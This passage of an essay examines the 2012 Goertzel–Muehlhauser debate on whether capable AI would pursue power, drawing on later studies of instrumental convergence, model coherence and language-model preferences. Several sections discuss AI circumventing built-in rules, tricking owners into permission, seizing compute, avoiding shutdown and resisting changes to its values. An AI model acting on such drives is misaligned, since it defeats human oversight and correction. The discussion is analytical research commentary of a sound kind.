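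Muehlhauser argued that if people hard-wired rules into a superhuman AGI to restrain it, the machine would see that it could achieve its goals better by getting around the rules. This is plausible for a rule that obstructs the machine's goals. It applies less well to the penalty in the example, which is part of those goals, so goal-content integrity would give the machine a reason to preserve it. The builders would still have to describe the penalty correctly, because a machine whose goals penalize taking property without permission might trick the owner into giving permission.

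### From a "wide range" of goals to "many" agents

Goertzel first objected that Omohundro's argument relied on evolution. He thought it might work for a population of separate AIs competing for resources, but not for a "mindplex", a network of minds that are less distinct from one another than human minds are. Muehlhauser agreed that a population of competing AGIs was unlikely but said the argument did not depend on one. Bostrom had also considered something like a mindplex, and suggested that software minds able to copy themselves and swap memories might care less about the survival of any one copy and more about the survival of their goals.

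Goertzel then accepted that some means would help with a wide range of goals, but denied that many agents would therefore pursue them. He argued that this conclusion assumes something like natural selection produces the agents, when people might instead engineer them carefully. Muehlhauser answered that selection isn't necessary, because an intelligent system works out how to achieve its goals and so will pursue whatever means help.

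Muehlhauser was right that a single machine with no evolutionary history can reason its way to seizing a data centre. But we can't infer from this how many machines will have goals that make doing so worthwhile. A "wide range" of possible goals might include few of the ones that engineers choose. Goertzel raised the same difficulty about random minds.

Goertzel also called the phrase "wide range" "somewhat weaselly". He said that if Bostrom had written "nearly all feasible" goals, the conclusion about agents would follow more easily, but he would reject the premise. Bostrom had made a claim about as strong just before his formal statement, when he described means that are useful for "almost any final goal".

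Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, worked out mathematically how much of this holds. He imagined an agent that always maximises its expected utility but whose final goals are unknown, so that no outcome is more likely than another to be its favourite. He defined power as the range of outcomes, and of probabilities of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. The agent is more likely to choose one option over another if the first leaves open everything the second does and more. It is almost certain to choose the first if that option extends its control in every direction.

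Real choices are seldom this easy to compare. Tarsney proved that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one such an agent is more likely to choose. For example, an agent might face four possible outcomes and have two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a 50 percent chance, with the other three sharing the remainder equally. An agent that likes three outcomes and dreads the fourth will prefer the first option, because it is then certain to get something it likes, instead of having a five in six chance. An agent that wants only one outcome will prefer the second, which gives it a one in two chance instead of one in three. Someone who doesn't know the agent's goals therefore cannot say which option gives it more power.

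Tarsney concluded that instrumental convergence contains some truth but may often predict little. It predicts more if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which an agent with almost any goal would want. It predicts less if the agent is one of many in a complex world and must give up a lot to seek power. This is nearly the reverse of Goertzel's view that the drives depend on competition, although Tarsney did not model natural selection. Tarsney's conclusion gives some support to the Institute's fear of a single machine that quickly becomes more powerful than everyone else. But Tarsney did not argue that real AI systems will have anything like random goals.

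Thorstad criticises an earlier result on similar grounds. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, for most ways of assigning rewards to states, keeping more options open tends to be the better choice. Being switched off leaves only one state, so most agents would avoid it. Thorstad imagines replacing the "off" state with a large "Dreamland" of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same reasoning, most agents would now go to Dreamland. If this seems absurd because the states in Dreamland are so alike, then counting states was also a poor way to predict whether agents would avoid being switched off.

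### Are capable machines optimisers?

To avoid arguing about the word "intelligence", Muehlhauser suggested talking about "optimization power", roughly the ability to shape the world according to one's preferences. Goertzel thought this naive. A dog might see a human as an "eating and mating power", he wrote, and be partly right while missing most of what humans do. Likewise, he expected ideas such as optimisation to explain little of a superhuman mind's behaviour. The comparison is fair, but a partial description can still give a useful warning, because a dog that expects a human to eat the last of the food will often be right.

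Muehlhauser's example of an optimiser was a machine whose final goal is to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He wrote that it would be very good at solving the problem "by whatever means necessary". If it could not find a proof with the computers it had, it would have a reason to look for more computers.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested something closer to Goertzel's doubt by measuring whether AI models fail consistently, as a machine pursuing the wrong goal might, or haphazardly. They usually had each model attempt a task at least 30 times, then divided its error into bias and variance. Bias is high when a model picks the same wrong answer every time, and variance is high when its answers change from one attempt to the next. They called the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence".

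The tests covered science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which their developers have since surpassed. Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Size had a mixed effect. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

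Harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, which could explain part of the result, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer ones were still more incoherent. However, the LessWrong post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments do not establish the conclusion.

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, makes a more basic objection. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's errors that is random, so a model that almost never fails can score as highly incoherent if its few failures are random. Such a model could still pursue a harmful goal very effectively. RobertM also notes that in most of the experiments larger models were no less coherent than smaller ones. In a reply, the research team accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant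 for superintelligence, and that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they had measured.

The study gives Goertzel limited support. It suggests that the models tested were not relentless optimisers on long tasks, but making random mistakes is different from drifting towards wiser goals.

### What language models seem to value

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for goals more directly. They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which the model would prefer. They then checked whether a single utility function could account for each model's answers. Such functions fit larger models' answers better. The largest models gave circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A) in less than 1 percent of the cases tested. In open-ended questions, they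 chose the option with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time.

Larger models also had more similar preferences, which fits the Interdependency Thesis. The researchers suspected that this was because the models were trained on much of the same data, so the similarity may not be an effect of intelligence itself. Not all the preferences were benign. Larger models' preferences were generally against gaining power by coercion, but GPT-4o's implied that one Japanese life was worth about as much as ten American ones.

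The researchers also asked models about futures in which the models' preferences had reversed. Larger models were more opposed to reversals of their strongest preferences, as Omohundro and Bostrom would predict. But the finding was about stated preferences, and the researchers said it did not show that models actively resist changes to their values.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found good reason for that caution in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They repeated the preference test on seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted new choices with 94 percent accuracy on average. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

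AI judges that were not told which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear benefit. The models were capable of better work, since directly urging them to try harder clearly improved it in 25 of the 28 combinations. They also did worse when winning would fund something plainly harmful, so the stakes sometimes mattered. But at least in these writing tasks, the models did not treat the outcomes they ranked highly in the preference test as goals to work toward.

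In his 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, Goertzel wrote that language models already show that intelligence and values are not orthogonal. He conceded in the same passage that an arbitrarily intelligent mind could "in theory" have an arbitrarily stupid value system. This concession is essentially Bostrom's thesis, so Goertzel's evidence concerns only what is likely in practice.

Goertzel drew part of his evidence from animals. He argued that mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and tend to be more compassionate, and that humans have broader compassion than most other mammals because they can empathise with more kinds of creature. But mammals also evolved to care for their young, which may explain much of their warmth. Bostrom had warned that an artificial mind need not share any of the motives that evolution tends to produce.

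Goertzel's other evidence was the effect of training on language models. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, reduced a model's political bias by training it to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to teach a machine good values. But if training can change a model's values without changing its intelligence, then its intelligence does not determine its values, and people could not rely on a machine to lose a stupid goal just by becoming more intelligent.

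## Whether formal argument or intuition should decide

### Why Muehlhauser began with method

Goertzel often admitted that his views about superintelligent machines rested on intuition. In the first message of their dialogue, Muehlhauser wrote that he suspected the two of them disagreed about how to reason as well as about AI. He noted that two scientists can share a method and still reach different conclusions, but nobody is surprised when scientists and theologians disagree, because they reason differently. He had only thin evidence for his suspicion, a line by the novelist William S. Burroughs that Goertzel had once tweeted, "Rational thought is a failed experiment and should be phased out." Goertzel replied that he didn't agree with the line and had mostly found it funny.

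Muehlhauser called his method technical rationality. It combines the laws of logic, probability theory and decision theory with what psychologists have learned about how people break those laws. Goertzel said this method had no track record. He contrasted it with "semi-formal rationality", the ordinary careful reasoning that produced science and technology. He admired semi-formal rationality for its results, though he thought it dealt badly with consciousness and ethics.

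Muehlhauser argued that science works because it comes closer than faith or tradition to perfect Bayesian reasoning, which uses a rule of probability to revise beliefs in the light of new evidence. He concluded that the successes of science also count in favour of technical rationality. Goertzel found this account of science naive. He argued that scientists usually treat something as evidence once most of their colleagues accept it as a real observation, and that probability theory leaves out much of how they come to agree. He added that scientists must assume that past patterns will continue, which nobody can prove, and he called this an act of faith.

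### Two arguments for probability theory

Technical rationality also has mathematical support, including a 1946 argument by the physicist Richard Cox. He supposed that a reasoner can express confidence in any claim as a number, and that these numbers meet a few conditions that sound like common sense. For example, two correct ways of working out the same thing must give the same answer. Cox argued that such numbers must follow the usual rules of probability, apart from a choice of scale. Mathematicians later added technical assumptions to make the proof rigorous.

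For example, suppose Ann wants to estimate the chance that it will rain tomorrow and her train will be late. She thinks there is a 40 percent chance of rain, and a 50 percent chance of a late train if it rains, which gives 20 percent for both. She could also start with the train. If she thinks it has a 25 percent chance of being late, and that rain is 80 percent likely on a day when the train is late, she gets 20 percent again. If she instead thought rain was 60 percent likely on such a day, she would get 15 percent, and her beliefs would contradict each other.

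The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti argued from betting instead. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it will rain tomorrow and a 60 percent chance that it will not. She will then consider $6 a fair price for a ticket that pays $10 if it rains, and also for one that pays $10 if it stays dry. If a bookmaker sells her both, she pays $12 and collects $10 in either case, losing $2. If her two figures added up to less than 100 percent, the bookmaker could profit by buying the tickets from her. De Finetti showed that people who would bet on their beliefs in this way are vulnerable to a Dutch book if and only if those beliefs break the rules of probability.

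Goertzel called these arguments "beautiful pieces of math" but denied that they apply to real minds, which have limited computing power. Ann can easily check her beliefs about one train. But to be sure that no two lines of reasoning conflict across 300 yes-or-no claims, she might have to consider more combinations of true and false than there are atoms in the observable universe.

De Finetti's argument has a similar problem. If Ann has no computer and must guess the millionth digit of pi, she might sensibly give each of the ten digits a 10 percent chance. But mathematics fixes the digit, so a reasoner with unlimited computing power would be certain of it. A bookmaker who has looked up the answer could sell Ann tickets on the wrong digits and be sure to win. She has broken the rules for an ideal reasoner, yet it is hard to see what she should have done instead.

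### Can a limited mind approximate the ideal?

Muehlhauser replied that probability theory is an ideal that finite beings can approximate. He also asked Goertzel how he would program an AI to form the most accurate possible model of reality, since a programmer can't be vague. Goertzel, who had recommended a balance of analysis and intuition, answered that he did not know, and that not everything needs to be precise. Muehlhauser said he would use approximations of Bayesian decision theory and Solomonoff induction.

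Solomonoff induction is a prediction method that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. It uses every computer program that would produce the data seen so far. Each program's weight halves with every extra bit of length, so short programs count most. The method then averages the programs' predictions according to these weights.

Suppose the data are 01010101 and only two programs fit. One is 10 bits long, repeats 01 forever and predicts that the next digit will be 0. The other is 15 bits long, prints 01 four times and then prints only 1s. The first program is five bits shorter, so it has 32 times the weight, and the chance of a 0 is 32 in 33, or about 97 percent. In reality, countless programs would fit. Some run forever without producing an answer, and no general procedure can identify all of them, so no computer can carry out the method exactly. Muehlhauser accepted this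 and claimed only that the method is provably optimal, with some qualifications, for a mind with infinite computing power.

His reply to Goertzel depends on what it means to approximate an ideal. A limited mind can imitate the ideal reasoner's method or try to get similar answers, and imitating the method may not be a good way to get similar answers. Suppose a doctor has one minute to make a diagnosis. A simple checklist is right 90 percent of the time. A full probability calculation would be right more often, but it takes an hour and is useless until it is finished. A doctor who starts the calculation imitates the ideal more closely but will make worse diagnoses.

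Muehlhauser would probably have told the doctor to use the checklist. When Goertzel questioned how much data analysts would gain from training against cognitive biases, Muehlhauser answered that if such training would make a project worse, technical rationality would recommend against it. Under that answer, technical rationality remains a standard for judging methods, but the doctor still doesn't know which method meets it. Doctors learn from using a checklist on patients that it works, which gives it the kind of track record Goertzel was asking for.

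Goertzel was therefore right that the classic proofs do not show that a limited mind should reason by explicit probability calculations. Researchers at the Institute, by then called MIRI, later worked on this gap. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a computable way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims, such as those about the digits of pi, and proved that no reasonably fast betting strategy could make unlimited profits from it at limited risk. But the method is far too slow for practical use. The ideal is more useful for catching mistakes, since Ann needs very little computing power to notice that 60 percent and 60 percent add up to more than 100.

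In practice, the two men's methods overlapped. OpenCog reasoned with probabilities and favoured short programs when learning new ones, for reasons Goertzel took from Solomonoff. He thought such tools useful but "not all-powerful".

Even full agreement on method might not have settled the argument about AGI. Suppose one person is 90 percent confident in the Scary Idea and another is 10 percent confident. Both then learn something that is twice as likely if the idea is true as if it is false. Bayes' theorem takes the first person to about 95 percent and the second to about 18 percent. Neither has made a mistake, but they still disagree because they started with different estimates.

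### Strong intuitions and weak conclusions

Goertzel ended Part 2 of his dialogue with Muehlhauser, in May 2012, by remarking that "the strings of reason are pulled by the puppet-master of intuition". He wrote that people at the Institute had strong intuitions and then made arguments for them that supported only much weaker conclusions. They felt that AGI was almost certain to kill everyone, he said, but could argue only that it "might plausibly" do so. Muehlhauser had already conceded that nobody had published a clear argument for the stronger claim. Goertzel thought the Institute's claim about a "wide range" of goals fell short of its intuition in the same way.

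He included himself in this criticism, since his hopes for OpenCog were also much stronger than anything he could fully defend.

This was a fair description of both sides, and it shows how little their arguments had settled. AGI might plausibly kill everyone, and OpenCog might plausibly turn out well. As with the six shared statements, people could accept both claims and still disagree about whether to build OpenCog, because the choice depends on how likely each outcome is. The two men judged those likelihoods mostly by intuition.

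### Whose intuitions should bystanders trust?

On 10 May, five days after Part 2 appeared, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often wrote on LessWrong, asked what people should do when strong intuitions meet weak arguments. He thought bystanders usually weight each side's view by how reliable they judge its intuitions to be. For example, if one side puts the chance of disaster at 80 percent and the other at 5 percent, a bystander who gives the first a weight of 60 percent and the second 40 percent would arrive at 50 percent.

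Wei Dai suggested doing this more deliberately. Bystanders could consider what kind of thinking produced an intuition, how many people share it, and how often each person's past intuitions were right. The people in the dispute could supply this information, and when making important decisions they could pretend to be bystanders and discount their own intuitions as an outsider would. He offered this as a question for discussion.

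Readers were already judging Goertzel's reliability. In Part 1 he said he strongly suspected that psychic phenomena such as precognition exist, and he called the Mickey Mouse goal "out of harmony with the Cosmos". One reader wrote that the exchange had made it much less likely that he was a careful thinker about AI. Another wondered whether his belief in psychic phenomena was a reason to doubt the intelligence explosion, which he also believed in. A third replied that this depended on what the reader knew beforehand, and that a claim does not become false because an unreliable person believes it.

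Some readers were also judging a position Goertzel did not hold. A commenter on Wei Dai's post argued that Muehlhauser had not quite understood Goertzel and had misled some of the audience as a result. The commenter cited a popular comment in which a reader wrote that Goertzel believed any AGI would end up friendly to humans. This was a misreading, since Goertzel had found the Institute's premise about random minds reasonably plausible. The commenter suggested that a third person who understood Goertzel's intuitions could have explained them to Muehlhauser.

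Another difficulty is that people had no actual AGI to check their intuitions against. One reader contrasted this with mathematics, where people develop good intuitions through years of work on similar problems.

Goertzel's intuitions about when he would succeed have been too optimistic. A reader recalled that he had run an AGI company with more than 100 employees during the dot-com boom and believed it was close to success when the bubble burst. In 2011 he estimated that OpenCog would take about a decade, but in 2026 he was still developing Hyperon and had not produced a human-level machine. These errors are a reason to give less weight to his next forecast, but they are little evidence about whether such a machine would be benevolent. Some commenters' prediction that OpenCog would kill everyone if it succeeded is also untested.

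### Starting a project and stopping one

Goertzel ended by saying that in a modern democracy, a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, even a large one, but that to ban someone else's project, people need either an "ironclad logical argument" or a lot of hysteria. He concluded that his intuitions about OpenCog could attract people to help build it, while the Institute's intuitions could not get it stopped. He acknowledged that Muehlhauser had not said he wanted to stop it.

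This describes how societies behave, but it doesn't show that they should behave that way. It makes sense to let people try things on a hunch when failure would mostly harm them. If the Institute was right about AGI, failure would harm everyone, and Goertzel's hunch would be a poor reason to accept the risk on other people's behalf.

Events in 2026 partly support his observation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) announced that his company, Anthropic, had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. When StanislavKrym (2026) shared the news on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether the company had simply reached a natural break between training runs.

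If the delay was genuine, Anthropic slowed its own work without anyone proving that the next model would be dangerous. But delaying one's own project is easier than stopping someone else's. Amodei called a general halt "infeasible and undesirable" and instead proposed laws to limit the speed of development. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in October, in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, that President Trump had resisted a slowdown for fear of giving China an advantage.

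Goertzel overlooked the effect of accidents, which can change people's minds without an ironclad argument or hysteria. According to Fortune (2026), a wave of incidents involving rogue AI prompted more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to sign an open letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow the most advanced AI development if necessary.

Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a September poll of 2,140 American adults in which 64 percent said AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent said too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans chose "too quickly". People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting to ban anyone's work. The poll also found that 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well.
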